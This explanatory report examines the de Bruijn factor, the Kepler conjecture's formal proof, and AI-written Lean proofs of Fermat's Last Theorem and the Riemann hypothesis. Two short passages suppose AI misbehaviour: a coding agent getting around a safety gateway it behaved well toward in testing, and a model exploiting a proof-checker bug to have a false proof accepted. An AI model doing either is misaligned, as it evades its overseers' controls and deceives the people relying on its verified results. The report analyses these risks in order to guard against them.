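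The formalisers blame the high factors for the three series papers mainly on steps the papers left out, especially Erdős and Straus. Lecture notes leave out less, which fits the lower factors for Szemerédi and Roth. But even with the notes, showing that a certain graph has three times as many edges as triangles took about half of a proof of over a hundred lines. Larson's paper has one of the highest factors, although the formalisers call Larson careful and clear. Some of what they had to add was detail that no reasonable author would write out.

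Automation, by contrast, lowers the de Bruijn factor. Besides `real_asymp`, Isabelle has Sledgehammer, which sends a goal to external provers and turns any proof they find into Isabelle text. Koutsoukou-Argyraki and Paulson partly credit Sledgehammer for their factor below 1.

A proof's length also depends on the formaliser's style. Edmonds and colleagues first described the parts of a graph as a numbered list V₁, …, Vₖ, as textbooks do, and had to keep renumbering it. Switching to an unnumbered set made the proof slightly shorter and clearer. Paulson cut his Gödel proof from 17,000 lines to 12,400 by polishing it and removing unused material, which lowered the factor from about 16 to 12. For the first incompleteness theorem alone, he counts 47,000 lines by O'Connor in Coq, 20,000 by Shankar, 7,700 of his own and 4,400 by Harrison in HOL Light. The four used different systems and definitions,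 and Paulson calls such comparisons "almost meaningless".

### The same theorems in different systems

Mario Carneiro's comparison in *Formalization of the prime number theorem and Dirichlet's theorem* comes closer to isolating the effect of the system. He compares his own Metamath proofs with earlier ones in HOL Light and Isabelle. Under Dirichlet's theorem, a sequence such as 3, 7, 11, 15, … contains infinitely many primes unless all its terms share a common factor. Every factor in the table except 4.66 is an estimate.

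| Theorem | System | Lines | Compressed bytes | D | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet | Metamath | 3,595 | 109,683 | 19.9 | 0.18 s |
| Dirichlet | HOL Light | 1,183 | 11,762 | 4.66 | 450 s |
| Prime number theorem | Metamath | 5,100 | 156,226 | 7.67 | 0.23 s |
| Prime number theorem | Isabelle | 19,713 | 97,470 | 4.78 | about 1,800 s |

Metamath's files contain every inference, so its checker doesn't search for proofs and finishes in a fraction of a second. Both factors for the prime number theorem are based on the same 37 pages of informal text, so their ratio of 1.6 depends only on the sizes of the formal proofs. For Dirichlet's theorem, the Metamath proof is more than nine times as large as the HOL Light proof, but its factor is only about four times as high because Carneiro worked from a longer informal text.

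Counting lines instead of compressed bytes would reverse the result for the prime number theorem. At 30 lines a page, the factor would be about 18 for the Isabelle proof and less than 5 for the Metamath proof. The Isabelle proof has short lines that compress well, whereas each Metamath line contains a great deal. Counting lines may therefore explain some of the difference between the 25 for Erdős and Straus and Wiedijk's figures near 4.

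### Counting results instead of lines

One can also count the separately stated results in a proof. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* does this for the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which Gowers, Green, Manners and Tao proved in a paper of about 13,000 words. Their paper has 17 named theorems, lemmas, propositions and corollaries, while the Lean version has at least 910 declarations, or about 54 for each named result.

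The ratio of 54 overstates the expansion, because Lean declarations include definitions and the 17 do not. Adding the paper's 67 numbered formulae and 15 to 20 prose definitions brings the informal count to about 100 and the ratio down to about nine. This is close to the factors measured in lines, but it doesn't measure length. A lemma counts once however long its proof is, and splitting that proof into ten small lemmas adds nine to the count. The count is more useful for judging how much a person would have to read to compare the two texts. DeDeo and Duede, who made the count, see the large number of declarations as an advantage, because each one states a readable claim that someone can check against the paper.

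### Can the factor predict the cost?

For a ten-page paper of 300 lines, the factors for the three series papers give estimates from 3,900 to 7,500 lines of formal proof, even though all three come from one team working in one system on closely related mathematics. A factor of 4 gives 1,200. These estimates are too far apart to plan a project with. Paulson calls the factor interesting to discuss but "difficult to do rigorously".

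Translating a sample passage first would be of limited help in estimating the factor for a whole paper, because the factor can vary widely between passages. In the same seven pages by Larson, an 11-line proof has a factor of 14 and a nine-line paragraph has a factor of about 67.

The size of the theorem's statement is no better a guide to the length of its formal proof. Blanchette, Haslbeck and colleagues tested this on Isabelle's online archive in *Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs*. They measured a statement's size by counting the distinct concepts in it, including those its definitions use, and fitted a quadratic curve relating size to proof length in each project. For about half of the projects, the curve explained less than half of the variation in proof length, or there were too few data to fit one. Among the projects where the curve fitted best, its leading coefficient ranged from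 0.07 to 21.29, so a curve fitted to one project is little help in predicting proof lengths in another.

Even a correct prediction of length would leave the working time uncertain. The ordinal theorem took about four months, or one month for every 1,150 lines, not counting two months on prerequisites. According to Carneiro's table, Harrison wrote the 1,183 lines of his Dirichlet proof in five days. Line counts also leave out failed attempts, and Paulson's first complete Gödel proof still contained thousands of lines from abandoned attempts. These rates are for people and may not carry over to AI systems that write formal proofs.

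The factor is therefore mainly useful for describing a finished formalisation. At best, it can predict the length of the next chapter's formalisation in the same book, with the same formalisers, system and library, which is the situation de Bruijn had in mind. For a new text, it is better to start by listing the definitions and theorems the text relies on and checking which the library already has.

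## The Kepler conjecture and the gaps its referees could not close

Unlike Koutsoukou-Argyraki and her colleagues, who formalised papers that had already passed their referees, Thomas Hales turned to a proof assistant because his referees had given up checking his proof. He and Samuel Ferguson had announced it in August 1998. It was a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramids in which greengrocers stack oranges. Such a stack fills π/√18 of the space, or about 74 per cent. Johannes Kepler stated the conjecture in 1611 without proving it.

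### What the referees had to check

A counterexample would be an infinite arrangement of balls, which no computer can search for directly. Hales divided space into cells around the balls, so that he only had to consider one ball and its close neighbours. He described the neighbours by a graph, with a dot for each ball and a line between balls that are close together. Any counterexample would produce what he called a tame graph, which satisfies a long list of conditions. One program listed the tame graphs, just over 5,000 in all, and another showed that none led to a counterexample.

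To rule out a graph, the program replaced complicated quantities with new variables. For example, the conditions x ≥ 2 and x + x² ≤ 3 can be simplified by replacing x² with y and keeping only the fact that y ≥ 4. Then x + y is at least 6, which contradicts x + y ≤ 3. Dropping the exact relation between x and y can only add solutions, so if the simpler system has none, neither does the original. These simpler systems are called linear programs.

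The argument also needed about a thousand nonlinear inequalities, in up to six variables. Other programs proved them by interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. For example, x − arctan x is positive for every x from 1 to 2. Subtracting the range of arctan x from the range of x doesn't prove this, because the result, [−0.11, 1.22], includes negative numbers. A better estimate, which also uses the function's derivatives, gives [0.108, 0.927] and proves the claim. If this estimate also fails, the program cuts the range into smaller pieces and tries again.

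The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to twelve referees. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, recalls that the review went on for years until the referees were exhausted and quit. Much of it took place in a three-year seminar at Eötvös University in Budapest. Hales, Harrison and colleagues (2009), in *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, quote the journal editors' account that the referees found specific assertions "essentially correct in every case tested", but that the many inequalities "having little internal structure" made it hard for people to check every step reliably. Alama and Kahle, in *Checking proofs*, give the verdict as "99% certainty".

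The code was a large part of the difficulty. Hales had written more than 50,000 lines in several programming languages, and Ferguson 137,000 lines of C, much of it copied from one place to another. According to Hales and colleagues, the referees gave only a "passing glance" to the 2,000 lines of Java that listed the tame graphs.

Checking a sample gives limited assurance about a proof like this. If exactly one of a thousand inequalities were false and the referees checked a hundred at random, they would have a one in ten chance of finding it. Hales and Ferguson had provided better protection against errors by writing separate programs for the inequalities and comparing the results.

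The *Annals* published a shortened version in 2005, and *Discrete and Computational Geometry* published the full proof in 2006, nearly eight years after submission. The *Annals* editors also issued a policy stating that referees might not check the computer part of such a proof line by line.

### How Flyspeck divided the proof

In January 2003, while the paper was still awaiting publication, Hales announced a project to formalise the proof, which he named Flyspeck after the initials of "Formal Proof of Kepler". Groups in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi collaborated on it. They finished in 2014, after an estimated 20 work-years, with about 500,000 lines of proof scripts. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams et al., 2015) describes four parts of the proof.

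| Part | What the team proved | Proof assistant | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | the conjecture follows from the three calculations | HOL Light | about 5 hours |
| Tame graphs | every tame graph is on a list of 18,762 | Isabelle | a few hours |
| Linear programs | none of 43,078 linear programs has a solution | HOL Light | about 15 hours |
| Nonlinear inequalities | nearly 1,000 inequalities hold | HOL Light | about 5,000 processor-hours |

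The list of tame graphs is longer than in 1998 because the team had changed the definition of "tame".

The team did not have to trust the software that solved the linear programs. For example, the inequalities x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15, x + y ≤ 6 and x ≥ 5 cannot all hold. Multiplying the second by 1.42 and adding it to the first cancels the y terms and leaves 2.42x ≤ 11.67, so x is less than 4.83, which contradicts x ≥ 5. Finding the multiplier 1.42 may take a sophisticated program, but checking it takes only arithmetic, so an outside program searched for the multipliers and HOL Light did the multiplying and adding.

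The inequalities had no such shortcut. HOL Light had to carry out every calculation as a chain of logical steps, which is far slower than doing the arithmetic directly on a processor. The team split the inequalities into more than 23,000 pieces and checked them in parallel on Microsoft's cloud.

### Joining the parts, and what remained to trust

In a single session, HOL Light proved this theorem:

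```
the_nonlinear_inequalities /\ import_tame_classification
==> the_kepler_conjecture
```

Here `/\` means "and", and `==>` means "implies". The proof of this theorem covers the text and the linear programs, and the theorem takes the other two parts as assumptions.

HOL Light normally accepts a theorem from another session only after rebuilding its proof. To collect the thousands of inequalities, the team made a modified version that accepts a theorem if its fingerprint matches one saved in the session where it was proved. The fingerprint is a short code, computed with MD5, that covers the theorem and every definition, type and axiom behind it. This guards well against accidental mix-ups but less well against deliberate cheating, because cryptographers have known since 2004 how to construct two texts with the same MD5 code.

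The team proved the result about tame graphs in Isabelle but needed it in HOL Light, so they translated its statement and definitions by hand and took the translated version as an assumption. Hales calls this "the weakest link in the entire Flyspeck project". The translation involves no mathematical reasoning, and both systems read the list of graphs from the same file, but a slip in one definition could mean that HOL Light assumes something Isabelle didn't prove. To save time, Isabelle had also translated its definitions into an ordinary programming language and run them there, so one has to trust that step too.

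A reader also has to trust HOL Light's kernel, which is a few hundred lines long. Mark Adams replayed the main part of the proof in another proof assistant, HOL Zero, so an error in that part is very unlikely.

Someone also has to check that the final theorem is the Kepler conjecture. Formally, it says that for every packing of balls of radius 1 there is a constant c such that, for every r ≥ 1, a spherical container of radius r holds at most

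πr³/√18 + cr²

of the balls' centres. The container has r³ times the volume of one ball, so, apart from effects at its edge, dividing by r³ gives the filled fraction. This is at most π/√18 + c/r, and c/r shrinks to 0 as the container grows. The team chose to count centres so that nobody would have to read a formal definition of volume. They also proved a companion theorem to show that the definitions behave as expected, for example that the square root of a non-negative number squares to that number.

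### An estimate of the factor

Hales describes the informal proof as a 300-page text and three computer programs. The table compares it with 500,000 formal lines in several ways.

| Informal source | Lines | D |
|---|---|---|
| Text, at 30 lines a page | 9,000 | 56 |
| Text, at 40 lines a page | 12,000 | 42 |
| Text and an 84-page unpublished appendix, at 30 lines a page | 11,520 | 43 |
| Text, at 30 lines a page, and all the 1998 code | about 196,000 | below 3 |

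The first three estimates overstate how much the text grew, because the formal lines also include work on the calculations. The last is too low, because it counts Ferguson's copied code and programs that the team later rewrote. The comparison is cleaner for the tame graphs, where 2,000 lines of Java became about 17,000 lines of Isabelle in the first formalisation, a factor of 8.5. Those lines include a proof that the program finds every tame graph.

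The division of the proof between text and calculation also changed. While Hales was preparing the proof for formalisation, the text grew to nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 Christian Marchal introduced a different way of dividing space, which made the text much shorter but required longer calculations. A de Bruijn factor based on pages alone would not count the work moved to the computer.

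The team predicted the work the project would take better than they could have predicted the formal proof's length from a de Bruijn factor. In 2009 they expected the project to take about twenty work-years and thought they were halfway through. By then they had a detailed plan, which they called the blueprint, and knew which background material HOL Light already had.

### What formalising brought to light

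Hales and colleagues report correcting hundreds of small errors. The 2009 errata include a misplaced decimal point (0.2274 for 0.02274) and a definition accidentally left out of the published version.

The most significant error was in the "main estimate", the hardest part of the text. To simplify a region, the original proof slides a group of points until the region's boundary becomes a simple polygon. Hales had not considered that another point might block the slide. The 2009 revision takes about 13 pages to prove that this never happens, so the original claim was correct but unjustified. The gap was found while Hales was rewriting the proof in enough detail to formalise it, before any proof assistant had checked that passage.

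Formalisation also uncovered a bug in the Java program. The faulty code never ran in the 1998 calculation, so the original list of graphs was complete. In an early draft of the blueprint, however, the bug caused the omission of two graphs, each a possible counterexample that nobody had ruled out.

None of these errors made the theorem false. The team formalised the blueprint, which differs from the 1998 proof in many places, so they do not claim to have verified that proof.

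### Which gaps mathematicians accept

The philosopher Don Fallis distinguishes three kinds of gap, which Hamami analyses in *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference*. In an inferential gap, the author has made a mistake, and the argument they have in mind is not a proof. The blocked slide is an example. Authors leave the other two kinds intentionally. In an enthymematic gap, the author knows the missing steps but does not write them down. The 2009 repair has several lemmas whose entire proof is "This follows by geometric considerations", which refers to a specific set of methods. In an untraversed gap, the author has not tried to verify directly that every step follows from earlier ones. Arguably the interval calculations were a gap of this kind, since no person had worked through them.

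The three can look alike on the page. A reader who sees "it is easy to check" cannot tell whether the author has checked the claim, or whether it is true.

Readers usually accept an enthymematic gap if the missing steps are routine and an expert could supply them from common knowledge. They may also accept a step they can't easily supply if they believe someone competent has checked it. That belief depends partly on what referees do.

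For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2023) interviewed 87 journal editors and 8 people who worked for publishers, and collected more than 100 referee reports and other documents. Referees typically look closely at the parts they expect to be difficult and at anything suspicious, rather than reading a paper line by line. They rarely find a plain mistake. More often they find a passage they cannot follow. Authors can often fill such a gap, but occasionally the attempt leads them to withdraw the paper.

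Smaller studies that Greiffenhagen summarises agree with this. Andersen interviewed seven mathematicians and found that referees consider the author's reputation and compare the results with what they already know. Geist and colleagues surveyed 13 editors, and only half expected referees to check all the details of a proof. An accepted paper may therefore contain steps that only its author has checked, or that nobody has checked.

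### Is published mathematics reliable anyway?

Many mathematicians think that it mostly is, because errors tend to be local and repairable. Most of the people Greiffenhagen interviewed thought mistakes were unavoidable but expected the community to find those in important papers. *Transferable and fixable proofs* similarly argues that a proof with non-trivial mistakes can be acceptable as long as it is "corrigible". The Kepler proof fits this view well, since it had hundreds of errors and none of them overturned the theorem. *Mathematics and the formal turn* (2023) gives another example. Sébastien Gouëzel tried to formalise a result in geometry by Vladimir Shchur, found an error and made a nontrivial repair.

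These examples may make informal proof look more reliable than it is. People seldom spend years formalising a theorem they expect to be false, and Hales had the time and the collaborators to repair any errors that turned up. Some errors also can't be repaired locally. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and it stood for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. The theorem is true, but nobody proved it correctly until 1976.

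The opposing view is that checking by readers fails when a proof is very long or relies on computation. Hales's referees are the obvious evidence, but there is also the case of the four-colour theorem. Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas tried to verify Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof of 1976, but soon gave up and wrote a new one, partly because checking the old proof would have meant entering 1,476 graphs by hand. Referees' usual methods help little with such proofs, because a list of a thousand similar inequalities has no key passage to concentrate on, and a false inequality need not look suspicious.

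The errors in the Kepler proof complicate this view. The 1998 list of tame graphs turned out to be complete, while the most significant error was in the written argument, the part that referees are trained to read. Length and complexity seem to have kept them from checking that part adequately too. The reliability of ordinary mathematics is therefore weak evidence that a proof too long for its readers to check is correct, even if every line is in plain language.

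### Would the same tolerance suit an AI system?

Some steps in a safety argument meet the conditions under which mathematicians accept a gap. In the coding agent example, many engineers could check whether the gateway's code blocks a given message, and they have checked similar code before. If the company writes "the other message types are similar", a competent reader can fill in the rest.

Suppose the company also argues that the agent will not try to get around the gateway, because it never tried to in testing. This step is not routine, and experts have no agreed body of knowledge for filling in the missing reasoning. In use, the agent may meet a situation the testers never thought of, much as Hales had not thought of the blocked slide.

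Others may not have checked the step either. Hales put his code on a public website, and his referees had years to study it. A company may keep its model and training data secret, and may replace the model before outsiders finish examining it. The company's reputation is also limited evidence. Greiffenhagen found that referees consider an author's track record only in the areas where the author has one, and a developer's record with older models may not extend to a model with new abilities.

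Errors in a safety argument may also be harder to repair. The Kepler proof could be repaired partly because the conjecture is true, and mathematicians had good reason to believe it before 1998. Carl Friedrich Gauss had proved it for packings whose centres form a regular lattice, and nobody had found a denser arrangement in nearly four centuries. A new AI system has no comparable history. If it is unsafe, its safety argument cannot be made sound, and users may be the first to discover the error.

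## Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis in millions of lines

The Flyspeck team took about 20 work-years to write 500,000 lines of formal proof. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic set its model Claude to work on Fermat's Last Theorem, and 11 days later it had a Lean proof of 13 million lines. In November the number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no written proof for people to read. Hales's referees had given up on checking a far shorter proof. Confidence in these two proofs therefore rests almost entirely on what computers can check.

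### How the cost fell

According to Hales, autoformalisation, which means using AI to translate informal mathematics into a formal language, became practical in 2026. In September 2025 the company Math Inc. had formalised the prime number theorem with AI, but people had to step in whenever the AI got stuck. In January 2026 Josef Urban reported that he had formalised large parts of a standard topology textbook in two weeks. In March, roughly a week after announcing a formal proof about sphere packing in eight dimensions, Math Inc. finished one for 24 dimensions, which was about 500,000 lines long before pruning.

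| Formal proof | Lines | Time | Lines per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture (2003–2014) | 500,000 | 20 work-years | about 100 per person |
| Topology textbook (January 2026) | 130,000 | 2 weeks | 9,300 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (August 2026) | 13 million | 11 days | 1.2 million |

The last column overstates the progress, because about 2.5 million lines of the Fermat proof are generated boilerplate and many others are copies of lines elsewhere in the proof. But even if only one line in ten counted, Claude would have written more in a day than a member of the Flyspeck team wrote in four years.

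Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the run used about six billion output tokens (the word fragments a language model produces), or roughly 460 per line of the finished proof. Few mathematicians could afford that. In a smaller experiment, Anthropic researchers spent three days using three personal subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes.

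### How Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's proof, including a companion paper with Richard Taylor, appeared in 1995 and fills 129 pages. The proof starts from the assumption that a solution exists and uses it to build an elliptic curve, which is a curve with a cubic equation. Wiles showed that this curve corresponds to a modular form, a highly symmetric function. A theorem by Kenneth Ribet then implies that there is a second modular form, of a type so restricted that none exists, so the assumed solution can't exist either.

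Those 129 pages cite many long papers, and Mathlib had little of the mathematics in those papers. Kevin Buzzard's project at Imperial College London, funded until 2029, plans to assume results known by the late 1980s and formalise the argument from there. Claude had to prove everything down to Lean's axioms. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, Claude followed a 154-page survey by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor. It also proved the deep theorems that the survey relies on, such as Barry Mazur's on the rational points of elliptic curves, in the special cases that Fermat's theorem needs.

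The first attempts failed because the AI agents lost track of what they had done and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic then moved the work to Prove2Me, a platform from Tianyi Peng's group at Columbia University. Prove2Me keeps a graph of theorem statements, with an arrow from each theorem to the ones its proof uses. An agent can prove an unproved statement from simpler ones, which other agents then prove separately. People wrote only one line of Lean, the statement of the final theorem. They also offered encouragement and advice on priorities, such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon".

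If an agent posts a false statement, the kernel will never accept a proof of it, but other agents may waste days trying to prove it or building on it. So agents usually reviewed statements before anyone worked on them. On the last day, one agent approved a statement by arguing that if two maps f and g agree after multiplication by r, then f and g are equal. This is false on the surfaces in question for the same reason as on a clock face, where doubling either 1 o'clock or 7 o'clock gives 2 o'clock. Another agent objected, and the first found its mistake and decided to post a correction.

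The agents were also poor at predicting how long a step would take. An agent estimated that one part of the proof would take "weeks", but it took two hours and 16 minutes, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the hard part.

The finished proof has 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas. In an assessment published by Anthropic, Claude reported that about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are verbatim copies of declarations elsewhere, and that one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Claude proved only special cases of Mazur's and Ribet's theorems, so it would be wrong to cite the files as formalisations of the general theorems. Mathlib's maintainers would not accept the code in its present form.

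### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function ζ(s), which takes complex numbers as inputs and encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part ½. If so, the number of primes up to x stays as close to its expected value as it possibly could. Alpöge's release also proves the analogous statement for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, …

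*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three stages:

1. For every small ε > 0 and for arbitrarily large Y, a certain combination of sums over prime powers is at most x^(1/2 + 9ε) at every x from Y to Y^(3/2).
2. If ζ had a zero with real part greater than ½, these sums would have to break that bound somewhere. So there is no such zero.
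3. The zeros other than −2, −4, … are symmetric about the line with real part ½. Since none lies to the right of the line, none lies to the left.

The last two stages use well-understood methods. The hard part is the bound, and Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea for it, a very long chain of "theta lifts", which carry symmetric functions from one group to another.

Alpöge dates the work from 6 October to 16 November. On 20 November he published a four-page note and a Lean archive of 175,187 files with around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, according to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026). The note only sketches the mathematics. He had also drafted a prose version with Claude, but it was more than 250,000 pages long, and he chose not to publish it.

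### A factor of about 1.7

The page count of the draft allows a rough estimate of the de Bruijn factor. Dividing 17 million lines by 250,000 pages gives 68 lines of Lean per page. If a printed page has 40 lines, then

D = 68 / 40 = 1.7.

This factor is lower than the one for Landau's textbook. The Lean proof of Huang's theorem about hypercubes has about 370 lines and a factor of 6.7, measured in lines. The Riemann proof is about 46,000 times as long, but its factor is a quarter as large. A very long formal proof can have an ordinary factor if the informal proof is also very long.

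Fermat's Last Theorem has no 250,000-page draft, and the same calculation with published papers gives a very different result. Anthropic's reference list has ten mathematical articles, totaling 624 pages, and two books, which the table leaves out.

| Informal text | Pages | Lean lines per page | D at 40 lines a page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat: the survey Claude followed | 154 | 84,000 | 2,100 |
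| Fermat: all ten articles | 624 | 21,000 | 520 |
| Riemann: the unpublished draft | 250,000 | 68 | 1.7 |

The Riemann proof's factor is so low presumably because its 250,000-page draft spells out most of the background mathematics, since Claude did not write Lean a thousand times more concisely for it. The articles on Fermat's theorem cite decades of earlier mathematics without repeating it, and Claude had to formalise whatever Mathlib lacked. Much of the Riemann proof is also background, and only 6.6 per cent of it belongs to the final argument, according to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

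Large factors may also be common when AI systems write the code. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow suspected in *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that the factor in his field is very large. One reader replied that three recent Isabelle formalisations, written with the help of language models, had factors of around 1,000. Another reader had found that heavy use of AI affects code size much more than the subject does.

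The figure of 1.7 is uncertain for other reasons besides the missing draft. Published line counts for the Lean archive range from 14.7 to 17.4 million, and a page could have 30 lines instead of 40, so the factor could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 2.3. A more serious problem is that Claude helped to write both texts. If it drafted the prose by paraphrasing the Lean code, we would expect a factor near 1, which wouldn't measure how much a mathematician would have left out.

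The estimate also applies only to the original release, which had 17 million lines. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a new Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. Volunteers had already tried to shorten the original by deleting everything the final theorem did not use, but they could remove only about 8 per cent, and their version never compiled. Since almost all of the original lines were in use, Sernau's group must have made most of the reduction by finding shorter ways to prove things.

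The old draft does not describe the short version, so the factor between them, which would be below 0.01, is meaningless. Jay assumes instead that the old ratio of code to prose still holds, and predicts a readable proof of under 1,300 pages. This is a guess, because Sernau's group wrote the code to be as short as possible and each page of prose may need fewer lines of it. The rewriting does show that the length of the first formal proof was a very poor guide to the length the theorem needs. Anyone who decides from a first AI-written proof that a safety claim's proof is too long to verify could be overestimating the length needed by a factor of 200.

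### How mathematicians checked the proof

Within about a day of the release, volunteers had checked enough for the Lean and Mathlib communities to certify the proof in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The statement lists four checks, which match four questions Buzzard had set out eight days earlier for any AI-written Lean proof.

**Compilation.** Compiling a Lean file runs its tactics and passes the steps they produce to the kernel. All 175,187 files compiled without errors, and dozens of people repeated the result. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) also confirmed that the Mathlib files they relied on were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, which rules out the possibility that someone had altered the library to make the theorem easier to prove.

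Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on. If an author leaves a gap with the placeholder `sorry`, it appears in this list as an extra axiom. For the Riemann proof, the list contained only the three standard axioms that Mathlib also relies on, one of which allows picking an element from any non-empty collection.

Two months earlier, the security company Trail of Bits had shown why the list of axioms matters. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a few lines of Lean that seem to prove Fermat's theorem. The code looks up one character of a text at an extremely distant position. Lean's definition gives the empty text, but the compiled program returned the whole text. A proof that uses both answers can conclude that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and anything follows from a contradiction. The kernel was not at fault, because the proof had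 used an option that trusts Lean's compiler, and this option appeared in the list as a fourth axiom. The Riemann archive used Lean 4.33.1, which still had the fault, but its list of axioms rules out this trick.

A redefined symbol anywhere in the 175,187 files could make the final theorem only look like the Riemann hypothesis. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file that imports only Mathlib and states the theorems without proofs. Two independent programs found that its statements exactly matched those in Alpöge's files. A person then only has to read Mathlib's definition, by which the real part of s is ½ whenever ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6, … The definition writes those negative numbers as −2(n + 1) for a natural number n, which is right because Lean's natural numbers start at 0. It excludes s = 1 because ζ has no ordinary value there. Experts had vetted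 this definition, and the definitions it depends on, as part of Mathlib. An AI-written safety proof of any length could go through the same comparison, but no library yet holds an agreed definition of "safe" to compare it with.

**Independent kernels.** Sutherland exported the proof as 61.6 gigabytes of plain data, with every step written out. The export contains no code to run, so even a malicious author could not use it to interfere with the checking. One independent kernel, nanoda, accepted it in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Another, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64. A third, lean4lean, checked the compiled files one by one. It stopped on five that exceeded its limit on the number of steps, but accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit.

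These times are short because, as with Metamath, the checker does not have to search for the proof. Compiling takes far longer. Jay reports 21 hours for the Riemann archive on a powerful rented machine, and the Fermat proof takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on 96 processor cores with 512 gigabytes of memory. When Buzzard tried to compile the Fermat proof, his computer ran out of memory, and he told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a large enough machine. Anyone without such help needs access to similar hardware to check the proof independently.

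Maier reports that by the morning of 22 November, Lean's own kernel had accepted every file but was still working through the full export. That run is less important now that the short version has been checked. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that six kernels accepted the 76,000-line proof on 26 November in a five-hour run. Its theorems are identical to the original ones, so the proof of the Riemann hypothesis no longer depends on the 17 million lines.

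### Could the kernels be wrong?

In August 2026 Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, published a postmortem of a soundness bug in Lean's kernel, a fault that can let the kernel accept a proof of something false. Buzzard's post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena, considers the argument that more such bugs could exist and that an AI system might exploit one to get a proof accepted. He thinks it goes too far to conclude that a Lean check is worth little.

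The worry about kernel bugs is more reasonable for AI-written proofs than for human ones. A mathematician who writes Lean starts from an argument and would hit a kernel bug only by accident. A model that has learned to produce whatever the kernel accepts may find it easier to exploit the bug than to prove the theorem. Trail of Bits found the fault in Lean's text handling while using an AI model, GPT-5.6, to review code.

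Independent kernels are a good defence because a false proof would have to exploit a fault in each one. Their authors wrote them separately and in different programming languages, so they are unlikely to share a programming mistake, but they could still share a flaw in the logic they all implement. Two kernels, con-leche and con-ron, address this with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided that set theory is consistent, which most of mathematics already assumes. The remaining doubt is tiny compared with the doubt about the 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, which twelve referees left at "99% certainty".

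### A proof that nobody could explain

When Alpöge released the proof, nobody could explain it from beginning to end, and he wrote that he had not mastered large parts of it himself. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collects the reactions. The mathematician Terence Tao compared three AI-assisted results announced that day by how "digested" they were. He placed a readable proof about fluid flow as the most digested and the Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean, as the least. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the proof to stand, since a Lean certificate is the strongest check available. But he added that "mathematicians of course won't be satisfied with 17 million lines of Lean" and thought that distilling the ideas would take years.

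Benjamin Friedman had made a more general objection a week earlier in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He believes theorems that Lean has verified, but calls that belief basically an appeal to authority. He thinks a mathematician knows a result only after studying it and failing to doubt it.

By that standard, mathematicians know rather little of what they use. Most of those who cite Wiles's theorem have not worked through his proof, and Greiffenhagen's interviews suggest that referees often don't check every line either. Lean's check is also easier to test than a referee's, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat it. Friedman's objection is stronger as a point about understanding, because a certificate gives a reader no intuition for why the theorem holds, and so no help in deciding what to try next.

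How much this matters depends on what one wants from the proof. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and they now hold unconditionally, whether or not anyone understands why. Volunteers have already combined the Lean proof with an earlier formalisation to obtain Robin's inequality, a bound on the sum of a number's divisors. But the proof covers only Dirichlet L-functions, and somebody would have to understand the argument to judge whether the method extends to the wider families for which mathematicians expect the same pattern.

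A readable proof can also be wrong. On the same day as Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months on the draft. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had told Vakil of problems in it.

Understanding may also come sooner than Aaronson expected. Besides the short proof, Sernau's group posted a readable version of about 300,000 lines with explanations and a guide. Within two days of the announcement, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo wrote a 265-page guide for the zeta function with several AI models. The guide is unfinished and still derives the central bound from thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove.

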